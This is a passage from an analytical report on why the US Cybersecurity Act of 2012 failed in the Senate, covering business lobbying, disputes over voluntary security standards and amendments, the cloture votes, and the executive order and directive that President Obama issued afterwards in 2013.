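Ridge believed that most companies did employ them well, since protecting their systems was in their "overwhelming interest". Collins answered that she had met many chief information officers who could not interest their chief executives in cybersecurity. Ridge said his own experience was the opposite, and neither offered figures. Collins had opened her questions by raising a breach of the Chamber's own network. Chinese hackers had spent at least six months inside it, and the Chamber learned of this only when the FBI told it in May 2010.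 Ridge asked why the FBI had taken so long, which was a fair point in favour of information sharing.

Even if Ridge was right about how carefully companies protected themselves, they had little reason to pay for protecting everyone else. Charney said that market forces were doing a good job, but added, "You cannot make a market case for the Cold War." Michael Chertoff, who had described the federal approach as "largely voluntary" when he was secretary of homeland security, had come to a similar view. In June 2012 he and three other former security officials appointed by President George W. Bush wrote to Senate leaders calling for government-imposed performance standards. Chertoff told reporters that business opponents were overlooking the "collateral damage" that a failure could do outside the company. If a company had left out a security measure because outsiders would bear the loss, complying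 would make it more secure, even if it wasted some time on forms.

Josten's argument was also much weaker against the July bill, the version he was attacking. An owner could avoid the certification paperwork by not applying. The one remaining duty was to report incidents, and the Chamber had some reason to object to it, because some failed attacks counted as incidents and companies might have had to file a lot of reports. Josten could argue that the rest of Title I would drain companies' resources only by assuming that its practices were not really voluntary.

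### Cost, duplication and the skills of DHS

Ridge listed five sets of federal rules that companies already had to follow, including the chemical-site standards, the electricity standards and three laws on financial reporting, health records and bank customers' data. He was right that a large company could answer to several regulators, but most of these rules had little to do with the danger the sponsors had in mind, since a law on patient records, for example, does not stop an intruder from wrecking a pump. Duplication was a realistic worry mainly for electricity, chemicals and finance.

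Both versions of the bill tried to avoid conflicts with existing regulation. The February bill included waivers. The July bill barred any practice that would keep an owner from complying with existing law, and told regulators on the Council to make sure that new practices did not contradict their own rules. Ridge also thought designating critical infrastructure was redundant, because companies and agencies had spent ten years identifying it together. But that work had not required most owners to secure the infrastructure it identified.

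The sponsors were poorly prepared to answer questions about cost. When Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, asked Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, whether anyone had tried to estimate the cost of compliance, she said she did not know. She expected many companies to be secure enough already and thought the rest should treat basic security as a cost of doing business. Ridge had no estimate either. He warned that outside audits would be costly for small businesses, but few small businesses own a system whose failure could cause mass casualties or disrupt a financial market.

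By the summer the Chamber was circulating a more alarming claim from Jody Westby, head of the consultancy Global Cyber Risk. In a Chamber statement quoted by Power Magazine, she said the bill would "put a federal agent inside most of these businesses' data centers". She added that its assessments and reporting could make the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting law known for its high compliance costs, "seem inexpensive". Section 104 of the July bill doesn't support the first claim. It allowed assessments only of owners who had chosen to become certified, and a certified owner could rely on its own sworn statement. If the Council suspected non-compliance or saw some other risk, it could send assessors and the owner had to give them reasonable access, but no federal agent would have been stationed in a data centre.

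The doubts about DHS were better founded, and some of the bill's supporters shared them. Baker, a former senior official there, told the committee that the department had "particular difficulty" attracting security staff and getting them through its hiring procedures. Charney noted that public agencies could not match his company's pay. An understaffed department might have written vague requirements, or approved whatever the first few companies submitted and made other companies copy it.

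The bill included new hiring and pay powers for federal security staff, and the July version divided the work among several agencies. Those provisions might not have been enough, but a shortage of skilled federal staff would also have hampered the Chamber's own plan, which called for government analysts to send companies "timely and actionable information" about threats. Companies also lacked some skills that the government had. Baker remarked that Baltimore's gas and electric company would not know how to deal with an attack by Russian intelligence.

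### Would the voluntary practices have become mandatory?

In its letter of 31 July, the Chamber accused the sponsors of using language that would "mischaracterize these standards as 'voluntary'" when, in its view, they were government mandates. The Business Roundtable told senators that the July bill "assigns broad new regulatory authorities" to federal agencies, and to sector coordinating councils where a sector had no regulator.

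The bill's text contradicts the Roundtable. Section 103(g), the clause on mandatory adoption, gave regulators no new powers, and section 105 repeated the point. The coordinating councils could propose practices and suggest ways of meeting them, but they could not enforce anything. Business Roundtable's *Working toward effective cybersecurity* (2012), which announced the letter the same day, acknowledged that the bill "does not create new regulatory authorities".

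The opponents' claim was stronger as a prediction. Electricity companies, nuclear plants and banks already had regulators with some authority over computer security, and the clause would have pressed those regulators to use it. Some regulators would probably have made the practices mandatory, so for owners in those sectors the practices could have been voluntary for only the first year or two.

Lawsuits might have put pressure on other owners. According to Dark Reading, Tom Kellermann of the security company Trend Micro supported legislation because it would create "a standard of care for critical infrastructures", which he compared to a fire code. In a negligence case, the standard of care is what a reasonably careful company would have done. After an attack, injured customers could have argued that an owner was negligent because it had ignored the federal practices. A court would not have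 had to agree, but a cautious owner might have adopted the practices to reduce the risk of losing such a case.

The Chamber was therefore right to expect that some of its members would eventually face binding rules, but wrong to say that the bill itself imposed them. For an owner like the water utility in the earlier example, which no regulator could require to adopt the practices, they would have stayed optional unless Congress passed another law.

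### The SECURE IT Act

Senators John McCain of Arizona and Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas led the group of Republicans who offered an alternative bill, SECURE IT. It would have made it easier for companies and the government to share information about threats, and it also dealt with cybercrime and the training of security workers. It had no security standards for critical infrastructure. The Congressional Record shows that Hutchison, McCain and six other Republicans submitted it as an amendment to replace the whole text of the July bill.

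Supporters of information sharing argued that it would improve security without adding to regulation, according to The Hill's *Senate votes down Lieberman, Collins Cybersecurity Act a second time*. This approach also had a better chance of becoming law, since the Republican-controlled House had passed a similar bill, the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA), in April. Its purpose was sensible, because a company can't defend itself against a method of attack it has never heard of, and companies wanted legal protection before they would tell others how intruders had got in.

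But better information would have helped only where ignorance was the problem. In the earlier hypothetical, where the measure cost $2 million and the owner stood to lose $50 million, it might have shown that the measure worked better than the owner thought. The owner would have broken even only if the measure cut the yearly risk by four percentage points rather than one, and would still not have counted the loss to outsiders.

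Lewis told the February hearing that since 1998 the government had worked on the assumption that companies would "do the right thing" if officials told them about the threat and brought them together. He compared the Senate bill without its section on regulating infrastructure to a car without an engine. SECURE IT would have removed some legal obstacles that had made the earlier efforts less useful, but it still relied on companies' willingness to do the right thing.

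### What the privacy groups wanted

Privacy groups worried that information sharing could lead to government eavesdropping, as Claims Journal's *Cyber Security Bill Dead After Second U.S. Senate Rebuff* (2012) reported. A company that passes on evidence of an attack may also pass on its customers' messages or personal details. This concern was unrelated to performance requirements for power plants, and it also applied to the Republican bills.

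In February, Lieberman said that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had called his bill's privacy protections the best of any cybersecurity bill so far. The competing bills were weak, however, and a coalition of groups wrote to the Senate on 10 May about the problems that remained in Lieberman's (ACLU, *Coalition Letter to the Senate Expressing Deep Concerns with the S. 2105*, 2012). The sponsors then tightened the rules on shared data. The early version would have let prosecutors use the data to pursue any crime, including copyright infringement and drug use. The July version limited this to computer crimes, according to the news site IVN, and made clear that constitutionally protected speech did not count as a cyber threat.

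By 31 July a coalition was defending the information-sharing title against amendment. In a letter published by the ACLU, the groups called the title "the privacy floor, and not the ceiling" and opposed replacing it with the provisions of SECURE IT. They took no common position on the bill's other titles. The Chamber, by contrast, complained that the bill would stop companies from sending threat information directly to the Defense Department and the National Security Agency. The sponsors replied that section 707 expressly allowed this to continue.

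Reason's *Cybersecurity Bill Gets Thumbs-Down in Senate* (2012) observed after the August defeat that the privacy changes had not won enough votes. Baker still thought the privacy groups were as important as the Chamber. He argued that they had made even CISPA controversial, which ruled out a smaller deal in which Congress passed information sharing and dropped the standards. If he was right, they did more to block the Republican alternative than to block the bill itself.

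### Business support

Several large technology companies backed the sponsors. Charney said that the February bill offered "an appropriate framework" for improving the security of government and critical infrastructure. Cisco and Oracle wrote that it would strengthen cybersecurity without interfering with how American technology companies developed their products. After the August vote, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, regretted the result. Congressional Digest reported at the time that most of the technology sector favoured the bill and many bricks-and-mortar businesses opposed it.

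Technology companies had less to lose. The bill exempted their products from regulation, and Cisco and Oracle praised it for that. When Johnson asked Napolitano why the bill also exempted internet service providers, she mentioned problems of international jurisdiction and added that the exemption "helps move the legislation along". Security companies could also expect more customers if power plants and pipelines had to meet a standard.

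Ridge made good use of this, arguing that if Cisco and Microsoft needed freedom from regulation to respond quickly to new threats, the same logic should apply to everyone else. The sponsors could reply that a software company sells to thousands of customers, while a power company runs the particular plant whose failure would black out a city. That difference justifies regulating the plant first, but it does not explain why the February bill also exempted the technicians who maintain the plant's software. Microsoft's support still has some value as evidence, because Charney conceded that the market would not meet the needs of national security, but it shows little about what an electric utility thought of the cost.

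### Rockefeller's survey of the Fortune 500

On 19 September 2012, Rockefeller wrote to the chief executives of the 500 largest American companies to find out whether the Chamber spoke for big business. He asked for answers within a month. Five of his eight questions were about each company's own security practices: whether it had any, who had developed them, how often it updated them, whether the board kept track of them, and whether the federal government had played a part. In the other three, he asked what concerns, "if any", the company had about a voluntary programme of best practices, federal risk assessments, and the identification of the most critical infrastructure.

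About 300 companies replied, including more than 80 percent of the largest hundred. In their memo of 28 January 2013, the committee's majority staff reported that:

- very few companies opposed the bill outright, and only some of those said that they agreed with the Chamber;
- many supported a voluntary programme, provided that it did not become mandatory;
- many feared inflexible, "one-size-fits-all" practices, duplication of existing programmes, or leaks of confidential information;
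- financial and electricity companies in particular worried about disruption to their relations with existing regulators;
- nearly every company that gave a thorough answer wanted more information sharing.

The companies also said they had often based their security practices on existing laws, the kind of rules Ridge considered a burden. This is some evidence that regulation had improved security, though the memo doesn't show whether the companies would have done as much without it.

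The survey has serious defects as a measure of business opinion. The staff worked for the bill's sponsor and gave no counts, so "many" could mean 40 companies or 200. They quoted the replies anonymously and selectively, as the law firm BakerHostetler noted in *Rockefeller Releases Results of Fortune 500 Survey on Cybersecurity* (2013). About 200 companies did not answer, and a company that disliked the bill may have stayed silent to avoid an argument with a committee chairman. Rockefeller had also told the executives what he hoped to hear. In the press release announcing the letters, the Senate Commerce Committee said he was challenging them to distinguish themselves from the "obstructionist politics" of groups such as the Chamber.

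Senator Rockefeller chose the companies he wrote to by size, so Starbucks, Hershey and Toys "R" Us received the same letter as Exelon and Duke Energy. A retailer could support standards for power plants at no cost to itself. He did not write to publicly owned water systems, which serve most Americans. The Chamber of Commerce's members were no more representative of the owners the bill would have affected, since nearly all of them were small businesses.

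The survey's worst problem was the wording of its questions. Rockefeller asked about practices for companies "to adopt as they so choose" and did not mention that regulators could make them compulsory, so executives who approved of the programme he described did not necessarily approve of the bill. The trade publication Next TV made this point in *Sen. Commerce Staff*, observing that the obstacle to a compromise had always been the condition that the programme stay voluntary. The survey does show that many large companies would accept a federal role in setting security practices, which the Chamber's letters gave senators little reason to suspect. But the companies that raised the question of whether those practices would remain voluntary had much the same worry as the Chamber.

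## Why did the bill fail even after its standards became voluntary?

Making the standards voluntary changed the most criticised part of the bill, but the sponsors still fell eight votes short of cloture in August 2012 and nine short in November. Republicans continued to object to DHS's role and the rules on sharing information, and the two parties could not agree on which amendments the Senate should consider.

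### The sponsors' concessions

Lieberman told the Senate in November that he had given up mandatory standards because "it was clear we were not going to get to 60 votes". He had often complained that senators who held out for everything they wanted would end up with nothing, and he felt he had to follow his own advice.

In his prepared statement for that debate, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee as *Senate Rejects Second Chance to Safeguard Most Critical Cyber Networks*, he said the sponsors had made the change reluctantly. They feared a "race to the bottom" in which some companies would save money on security to gain an advantage over competitors, while others would stay out of the programme because they did not realise how vulnerable they were. Rockefeller still preferred regulation, and Reid called the revised bill "much weaker than I think it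 should be", according to the Congressional Record. The sponsors had weakened the bill to win votes, not because they thought it would work better.

The sponsors took some of their ideas from a bipartisan group led by Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat. Talks continued after the sponsors introduced the July bill. Dianne Feinstein of California, a sponsor who chaired the Intelligence Committee, said that a dozen or more senators met every day. Republicans voted 34 to nine on 26 July to take up the bill, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 185*. The 34 were agreeing only to start the debate, and many of them wanted major changes.

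Feinstein also met the Chamber of Commerce several times. She said its biggest concern about the information-sharing title was that the liability protection was too weak, so she asked it to send better wording, but it never did. This is only her account, but if it is accurate, the Chamber was not trying very hard to reach a deal.

The sponsors could have improved the wording without the Chamber's help, because other business groups had told them what they wanted. The Congressional Record's *African Growth and Opportunity Amendment Act* (2012), which also covers the cybersecurity debate of 2 August, includes two of these groups' letters. The July bill gave companies immunity for sharing threat information with one another only in certain cases, chiefly if they also sent it to a federal exchange within a reasonable time. The National Association of Manufacturers and TechAmerica, a technology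 trade association that supported much of the bill, objected to this condition.

TechAmerica also wanted owners who joined the voluntary security programme to be immune from compensatory as well as punitive damages. The sponsors could have met the request on information sharing by deleting a condition. Barring compensatory damages would have been a much bigger concession, because people harmed by an attack could not have recovered their losses from the owner.

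### The fight over amendments

By 31 July senators had proposed more than 90 amendments, according to Next TV's *Senate Cybersecurity Bill Fails to Make It to Floor Vote*. One Republican amendment would have repealed the health-care law. Republicans also wanted to ban certain abortions in the District of Columbia, according to Nextgov's *Cybersecurity bill fails to advance in Senate*. Democrats proposed unrelated measures too. Patrick Leahy of Vermont, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, wanted to make it easier for video services to share what their customers watched, with the customers' consent. Collins said it was "astonishing" that both parties had filed irrelevant amendments.

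That day Reid filed a motion for cloture, only five days after the Senate had agreed to take up the bill. He also "filled the amendment tree", which meant that other senators could not offer amendments unless he made room for them. Only a limited number of amendments can be pending at once, and the majority leader can use up all the places himself because he has the right to speak first. Five of Reid's seven amendments merely changed a deadline or the bill's effective date. One changed "180 days" to "170 days", and another changed "170" to "160".

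Cloture would have limited amendments to those germane to the bill, which would have ruled out the health-care proposal. But with every slot for amendments already filled, a Republican who voted for cloture had to trust Reid to allow any amendments at all. Snowe, who supported cloture, reminded senators that Reid had promised "a thorough and open debate" at the start of the year.

The two sides disagreed about how close they had come to a deal. On 31 July Whitehouse called them "tantalizingly close", while the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, thought a bill was several weeks away, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *Reid Invokes Cloture As Cybersecurity Bill Prospects Dim*. McCain said his group had offered to vote for cloture if Reid reserved places for 10 to 15 amendments on a defined set of issues, in case talks in August failed. Lieberman said the Republicans had cut their list only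 to 58 amendments, some of them irrelevant. He said Reid would have brought the bill back in September if they had agreed on a limited list of relevant ones.

Both accounts may be true. McCain could offer his own group's votes, but he could only try to persuade other Republicans to withdraw their amendments. He also described the 10 to 15 as "placeholder" amendments, so Reid would probably have had to promise votes on them before seeing their final wording.

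McCain's offer could have been decisive if "our group" meant the eight senators behind SECURE IT, the Republican alternative. Seven of them voted against cloture on 2 August. Their votes, together with Reid's, would have brought the total to exactly 60.

### The vote of 2 August

The Senate voted 52 to 46 in favor of cloture, according to the official roll call in the Congressional Record's *Cloture Motion* (2012). Some reports got this wrong. *Cybersecurity Act of 2012 Fails in Senate* (Larose, 2012) repeated CNN's figure of 42 to 46, and Next TV wrote that the Senate had voted 52 to 46 "not to invoke cloture", when the majority had voted to invoke it.

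Five Republicans voted for cloture: Collins, Snowe, Scott Brown of Massachusetts, and both Indiana senators, Dan Coats and Richard Lugar. Six Democrats voted against it: Reid, Mark Pryor of Arkansas, Max Baucus and Jon Tester of Montana, and Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden of Oregon. Two Republicans, Mark Kirk of Illinois and Marco Rubio of Florida, were absent.

Reid voted no so that he could ask for the vote to be reconsidered, which Senate rules allow only a senator on the winning side to do. He asked as soon as the presiding officer had announced the result, and a Lawfare post at the time guessed that this was his purpose. Counting Reid, the sponsors had 53 supporters. None of the other five Democrats who voted no explained his vote in the debate that day, though Wyden had pressed the sponsors for stronger privacy protections. Even if all six had voted yes, the total would have been 58, so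 the sponsors would still have needed two more Republicans.

Kyl voted no, although the sponsors had used some of his group's ideas. He said Reid had filed for cloture too early and two days were not enough for such a far-reaching bill. Coats had just called Reid's refusal to accept a package of amendments "despicable", but he voted yes.

### The events of autumn 2012

On 15 August a virus called Shamoon erased the hard drives of 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and replaced their files with an image of a burning American flag. A similar attack hit RasGas, a natural gas company in Qatar. Over five weeks in September and October, attackers flooded the websites of at least nine large American banks, including Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, with traffic. They disrupted each site for a day or two and then moved on to another. Lieberman told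 the Senate that Iran was suspected of attacking the energy companies, and that some intelligence officials also suspected it or its agents of attacking the banks.

Leon Panetta, the secretary of defense, cited these attacks in a speech in New York and warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. He said an attacker could derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate the water supply of major cities, or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country.

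The sponsors used the attacks to argue that the Senate should reconsider. Shamoon was good evidence that attackers were willing to destroy a company's data, not just steal it. But it erased office files in Saudi Arabia, and the attacks in the United States disrupted bank websites without destroying the systems behind them. Finance already had more federal security requirements than any other sector. The attacks were therefore weak evidence that Title I's new standards would have helped, and Panetta's examples of attacks on power and water systems were still hypothetical.

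The White House had meanwhile drafted an executive order on cybersecurity. Lieberman argued that this gave business a reason to prefer the bill, because Obama could set standards under existing law but could not protect companies from lawsuits.

### The vote of 14 November

Reid brought the bill back a week after the election, in the lame-duck session before the new Congress took office. The Senate debated it for about an hour.

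Shortly before the vote, McCain said the bill could move forward if senators could debate and vote on about five amendments. Lieberman answered that he was sure Reid would allow five. But McCain voted no, and the motion failed by 51 votes to 47. The Hill reported that Reid said afterwards he would have allowed the five amendments. He also declared cybersecurity "dead for this Congress".

Only two senators switched their votes. Reid changed tactics and voted yes, while Coats switched to no. Rubio, who had been absent in August, also voted no. Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat who had supported the bill in August, was absent, and so was Kirk. The same five Democrats voted no, again without explaining why in the debate.

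| Vote in 2012 | Yes | No | Republicans voting yes | Democrats voting no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July, cloture on taking up the bill | 84 | 11 | 34 | 2 |
| 2 August, cloture on the bill | 52 | 46 | 5 | 6, including Reid |
| 14 November, cloture on the bill | 51 | 47 | 4 | 5 |

All three votes were procedural, and the Senate never voted on passing the bill. A majority voted for cloture both times it failed, so the bill would probably have passed if it had needed only a simple majority.

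### Did lobbying defeat the bill?

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Cybersecurity Legislation Vote* blamed the August defeat on obstruction "driven by special interest groups seeking to avoid accountability". Reid said the Chamber had "sucked in most all of the Republicans".

The timing partly supports this explanation. Republican votes for cloture fell from 34 on 26 July to five on 2 August, and between the two votes the Chamber warned senators that it might include the bill in its scorecard. But the Chamber had also opposed taking up the bill, and 34 Republicans voted to do so anyway. That first vote was only to begin debate and carried little political risk, so the drop does not show how many senators' minds the Chamber changed.

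Many Republicans already shared the Chamber's views. Saxby Chambliss of Georgia, a sponsor of SECURE IT, said the basic disagreement was over whether the government or companies knew better how to protect private systems. A senator who trusted companies more had reason to oppose a federal council that approved security practices, even without lobbying.

Lobbying better explains why the sponsors gained so little by making the standards voluntary. They had hoped the change would satisfy business and that Republican senators would follow. Instead, groups representing banks, insurers and securities firms wrote on 1 August that the July bill "would likely create a mandatory regulatory regime". In November, Chambliss cited business opposition as a reason for voting no. Without business support, Republicans had little political reason to accept a compromise many already disliked.

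### Amendments and the election

The dispute over amendments can explain the August defeat if McCain's group would have kept its side of the bargain. The bill itself needed only a majority, so the group could have let it pass without supporting it. Reid may have lost the bill by refusing to wait. But he had reason to doubt that waiting would help, because Republicans outside McCain's group still wanted votes on unrelated subjects.

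The dispute over amendments is a weaker explanation for the November defeat. McCain asked for five amendments and Lieberman told him he would get them, yet nobody switched their vote to support the bill. Republicans could reply that they had only Lieberman's word. Chambliss complained that Reid had filled the amendment tree in the summer and that nothing had changed since, and Hutchison was still saying the Senate would not be able to amend the bill. But if only the five amendments divided them, Reid and McCain could have agreed to postpone the vote.

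The election probably made the August dispute worse. A vote on repealing the health-care law would have given both parties campaign material three months before polling day, and Lieberman complained that senators were using the bill to take "political shots". But the election was probably not the main obstacle, because the sponsors did not gain support once it was over.

The lame-duck session also left little time for the bill. In a letter on the day of the vote, the Chamber said it would be "ill-advised" to write a cybersecurity bill on the Senate floor in those weeks. Hutchison wanted the committees to start again in the new year if the parties could not agree. The calendar gave opponents a respectable reason to delay at both votes, but many of them also disliked what was in the bill.

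### Distrust of the Department of Homeland Security

Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, attacked DHS's record on regulating chemical sites, the closest existing model for the February bill. He said the department had spent nearly $500 million on the programme and, after five years, had only begun to approve security plans for more than 4,000 facilities. He also cited a Senate subcommittee's report that described DHS's "fusion centers", which share intelligence with state and local authorities, as "pools of ineptitude, waste, and civil liberties intrusions".

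Making the standards voluntary did not answer this serious objection, because an incompetent department could have delayed or mismanaged a voluntary programme too. The July bill reduced that risk by giving the decisions to a council of several agencies. Some supporters shared Grassley's doubts. Barbara Mikulski, a Maryland Democrat, said she was still sceptical about DHS but less so than before, and Snowe worried that its bureaucracy would grow too large. Both voted for cloture, so distrust of DHS alone did not decide how senators voted.

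Senators also disagreed over information sharing. SECURE IT's sponsors wanted companies to have legal protection when they sent threat information straight to defence agencies. The July bill instead gave companies immunity for sending it to a civilian exchange, which Feinstein expected to be part of DHS. Grassley called this a bottleneck. Feinstein replied that the exchange would pass the information to other agencies automatically and instantly. General Keith Alexander, who led both the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, supported a civilian exchange.

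The sponsors could not easily concede this point. Feinstein said a military exchange was "a complete non-starter" for several senators, and that the sponsors had worked on the wording with Durbin, Franken, Coons, Akaka, Blumenthal and Sanders, among others. All six voted for cloture both times. If the sponsors had accepted McCain's position, they might have lost about as many votes on the left as they gained on the right. This conflict explains better than the arguments about regulation why the negotiations could fail even after the sponsors gave up mandatory standards.

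### Would Senate passage have produced a law?

The House had already shown that it preferred a bill on information sharing alone when it passed CISPA. This gave Republican senators another reason to resist a compromise, since they could expect the House to reject the standards even if the Senate accepted them. A Wall Street Journal editorial, which Hutchison put in the official record on 2 August, predicted that the Senate bill had "little shot" of surviving negotiations with the House without substantial changes.

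The White House had threatened to veto the House bill over privacy, and Feinstein said Obama would not sign it as it stood. Hutchison argued that SECURE IT could pass the House and reach the president, but she gave no reason to think he would sign it. SECURE IT raised similar privacy concerns and omitted the standards he wanted.

If the Senate had passed its bill, negotiators from the House and Senate would have had to agree on a single text and both chambers would have had to approve it. Senators could have filibustered that text too. Lieberman cited the negotiations as a reason to vote for cloture, because critics would get another chance to change the bill. But the negotiations would also have given the House another chance to remove the standards, and Senate Republicans who had let the bill through only to keep it moving would have had little reason to defend the standards.

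If the August vote had succeeded, negotiators would have had about five months for these talks, interrupted by the election campaign. By the November vote, only a few weeks remained, and Congress was also trying to avert large automatic tax rises and spending cuts. A successful vote in August could therefore have led to a law, but one in November probably would not have. The easiest deal would have combined information sharing, which the House wanted, with stronger privacy protections, and dropped the security standards or kept only a token version of them.

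## What could the 2013 executive order do without Congress?

On 12 February 2013, three months after the bill's second defeat, President Obama signed Executive Order 13636 (the 2013 order). He told federal agencies to share more threat information with companies, had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead the writing of a voluntary security framework, and asked regulators whether their existing rules were strong enough. The same day, he issued Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21), which reorganised the government's own work on infrastructure. The White House called the order a "down-payment on expected further legislative action" because it could not change what companies had to do or what people could sue them for.

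### What a president can order

A president can tell executive agencies what to study, what to publish and how to use the powers Congress has given them, but creating a new legal duty for private companies, backed by penalties, takes a statute. *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (Fischer, Liu and colleagues, 2013), an analysis written for Congress, assessed the order using three categories that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's express or implied will.

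Existing law clearly allowed some of what Obama wanted. Congress had already let DHS regulate security at chemical plants and the Coast Guard regulate it at ports, so he could direct both to consider cybersecurity standards. His authority to have DHS list the riskiest infrastructure was less clear. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 arguably allowed it, and the Constitution lets a president demand written opinions from the heads of departments. But federal laws protecting electronic communications barred him from letting telecommunications companies monitor their networks more aggressively for attacks, and the order did not attempt to do so.

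Obama also could not offer the protection from punitive damages that the July bill promised to certified owners. Fischer and colleagues doubted that a president acting without Congress could take away people's right to sue under common law or contract law. They pointed out that the order might even increase companies' legal risk. Injured customers could cite the government's recommendations as evidence of the standard of care, and a company that had ignored a federal warning might be easier to sue.

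Congress has made some regulators independent of the president, including the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The White House acknowledged in 2014 that an executive order could not direct such agencies, although they regulated much of the country's critical infrastructure. The 2013 order, published in the Federal Register as *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013), only "encouraged" them to consider what they could do. It also gave agencies no new power to regulate and no new money.

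### Threat warnings and voluntary standards

Section 4 of the order gave the attorney general, the secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence 120 days to issue instructions for producing unclassified reports on threats to specific targets. DHS and the Justice Department then had to get each report quickly to the company at risk and track what happened to it. Companies with the right security clearances could also receive classified reports, and the order told DHS to process clearances for infrastructure companies faster. The FBI apparently used this provision within months to talk to banks that were under attack.

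The order also required DHS to extend its Enhanced Cybersecurity Services programme to every infrastructure sector. The programme grew out of a 2011 pilot in which the National Security Agency gave defence companies "signatures", patterns that help identify known attacks. In the expanded version, DHS gave classified threat data to commercial security providers instead of sending it directly to infrastructure owners. DHS had already opened the programme to all sectors in January 2013, a month before Obama signed the order, so critics had some reason to say the order added little to existing work.

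Under the order, information would flow only from the government to companies. Rosenzweig (2013), a former DHS official, noted in *President Obama's Cyber Executive Order* that companies also needed to share information with the government and with one another, but could not do so effectively without legislation and liability protection. The order's privacy provisions required agencies to consult their privacy officers and DHS to publish a yearly assessment of the risks. Rosenzweig liked these provisions but called them "weak tea" by the standards of privacy groups.

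Section 7 of the order gave NIST 240 days to publish a preliminary framework of standards and practices, and a year to publish the final one. NIST had to use existing industry standards wherever possible and invite public comment. Under the July bill, each sector would have proposed its own practices, whereas the order called for a common framework that sector agencies could supplement with their own guidance. Fischer and colleagues found no precedent for this arrangement in the major bills of the previous four years, although several would have given NIST a larger role in cybersecurity.

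Rosenzweig wrote that anyone who thought 240 days was enough was "an unfettered optimist". NIST published the preliminary framework on 22 October 2013, only 12 days late, and the final version in February 2014. Hundreds of organisations contributed.

Section 8 required DHS to set up a voluntary programme to help companies adopt the framework. The department created the Critical Infrastructure Cyber Community, which explained the framework to infrastructure owners and collected their suggested improvements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014).

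### The confidential list

Section 9 gave DHS 150 days to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident "could reasonably result in catastrophic regional or national effects" on public health or safety, the economy or national security. DHS had to update this list every year. The list could not include commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services.

The order's definition was broader than those in the bills. It did not require mass casualties or evacuations, and it could cover a release of toxic gas from a chemical plant, which the bills arguably missed. Obama could use a broad definition because DHS would impose no security requirements on the listed owners. DHS would confidentially tell each owner that it was on the list and why, and the owner could ask it to reconsider.

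Rosenzweig remarked that after an owner received its notice, "Nothing more happens!" He still expected the notices to have a powerful effect. If an owner ignored one and later suffered an attack, officials could say they had warned it. This would matter most to executives who thought the warning would become public. Because the list was confidential, customers and investors could not pressure a company before an attack.

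The order did require sector agencies to report to the president each year on how far listed owners were taking part in the voluntary programme. One industry witness warned a Senate committee in March 2013 that if the government published this information, companies might feel forced to adopt prescriptive standards. Others thought the criteria for listing systems were so vague that DHS might include too many or miss important ones. GAO had raised similar concerns about an older DHS list of priority infrastructure.

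### PPD-21

The companion directive, the White House's *Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, covered both physical and cyber threats. It replaced President Bush's 2003 directive but kept the system of sector agencies and voluntary cooperation. It reduced the number of sectors from 18 to 16 and made DHS the sector agency for eight and joint sector agency for two more. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept responsibility for water, the Department of Energy for energy, and the Treasury for finance.

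Obama wanted DHS to run two national centres, one for physical infrastructure and one for cyber infrastructure, and to combine their information. Analysts would use the combined information to work out how a failure in one sector might spread to others. Obama called energy and communications "uniquely critical" because every other sector depends on them.

Most of PPD-21's deadlines were for plans and studies. DHS had 120 days to explain which federal offices did what, 150 days to evaluate the partnership with industry, and 240 days to update the national infrastructure plan and demonstrate a system for monitoring threats in nearly real time. The department missed the October 2013 deadline for the plan, and industry representatives reportedly criticised a draft. The evaluation might have led to better cooperation, but the directive expressly left every agency's legal authority unchanged.

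Later presidents can also easily replace directives like PPD-21. President Joe Biden replaced PPD-21 with National Security Memorandum 22 in 2024 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In March 2025, President Trump ordered a review of federal infrastructure policy that included Biden's memorandum, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### What the agencies concluded in 2014

Section 10 of the order came closest to regulation. Executive agencies that regulated infrastructure security had to compare their rules with the preliminary framework and decide whether those rules were sufficient for current and expected risks. They also had to tell the president whether they had clear authority to impose requirements based on the framework, and what further authority they needed. If their rules were insufficient, they had 90 days from the publication of the final framework to propose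 ways to reduce the risk. They then had two years to report any requirements that were ineffective, conflicting or too burdensome.

The order required agencies to propose action if they found their rules insufficient, but as Fischer and colleagues noted, it did not say that they must issue new requirements. This provision was a weaker version of section 103(g), the July bill's clause on mandatory adoption. Rosenzweig called it the order's "real sting", but he overstated its effect when he said it directed agencies to make the framework mandatory.

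In 2013 Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, said new regulations could provide a "backstop" for water, electricity, banking and health care, according to Carlton Fields' *White House Cyber Security Coordinator Warns Regulations are Needed*. In a post that Mondaq dates to 22 May 2014, he announced that new regulations were unnecessary because existing rules, "when complemented with strong voluntary partnerships", could mitigate the risks. He promised that agencies would spend the next two years making those rules clearer and more efficient. He also wrote that the study "supports our current voluntary approach", E-Commerce Times reported.

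Only three agencies had to submit reports:

- The EPA covered drinking water and wastewater.
- The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) covered medical devices, electronic health records and health exchanges. It judged its own requirements adequate, according to Health Exec's *White House*.
- DHS covered chemical facilities and transportation.

The review therefore left out most sectors, partly because, as Daniel explained, independent regulators were responsible for much of the country's infrastructure. Section 10 also applied only to agencies that already regulated security, so the sectors with the weakest rules were among the least likely to get a review. If a sector had no regulator, there was no agency to report that it needed one. Information technology, for example, had DHS as its sector agency, but in 2008 GAO had found no federal cybersecurity requirements for the sector.

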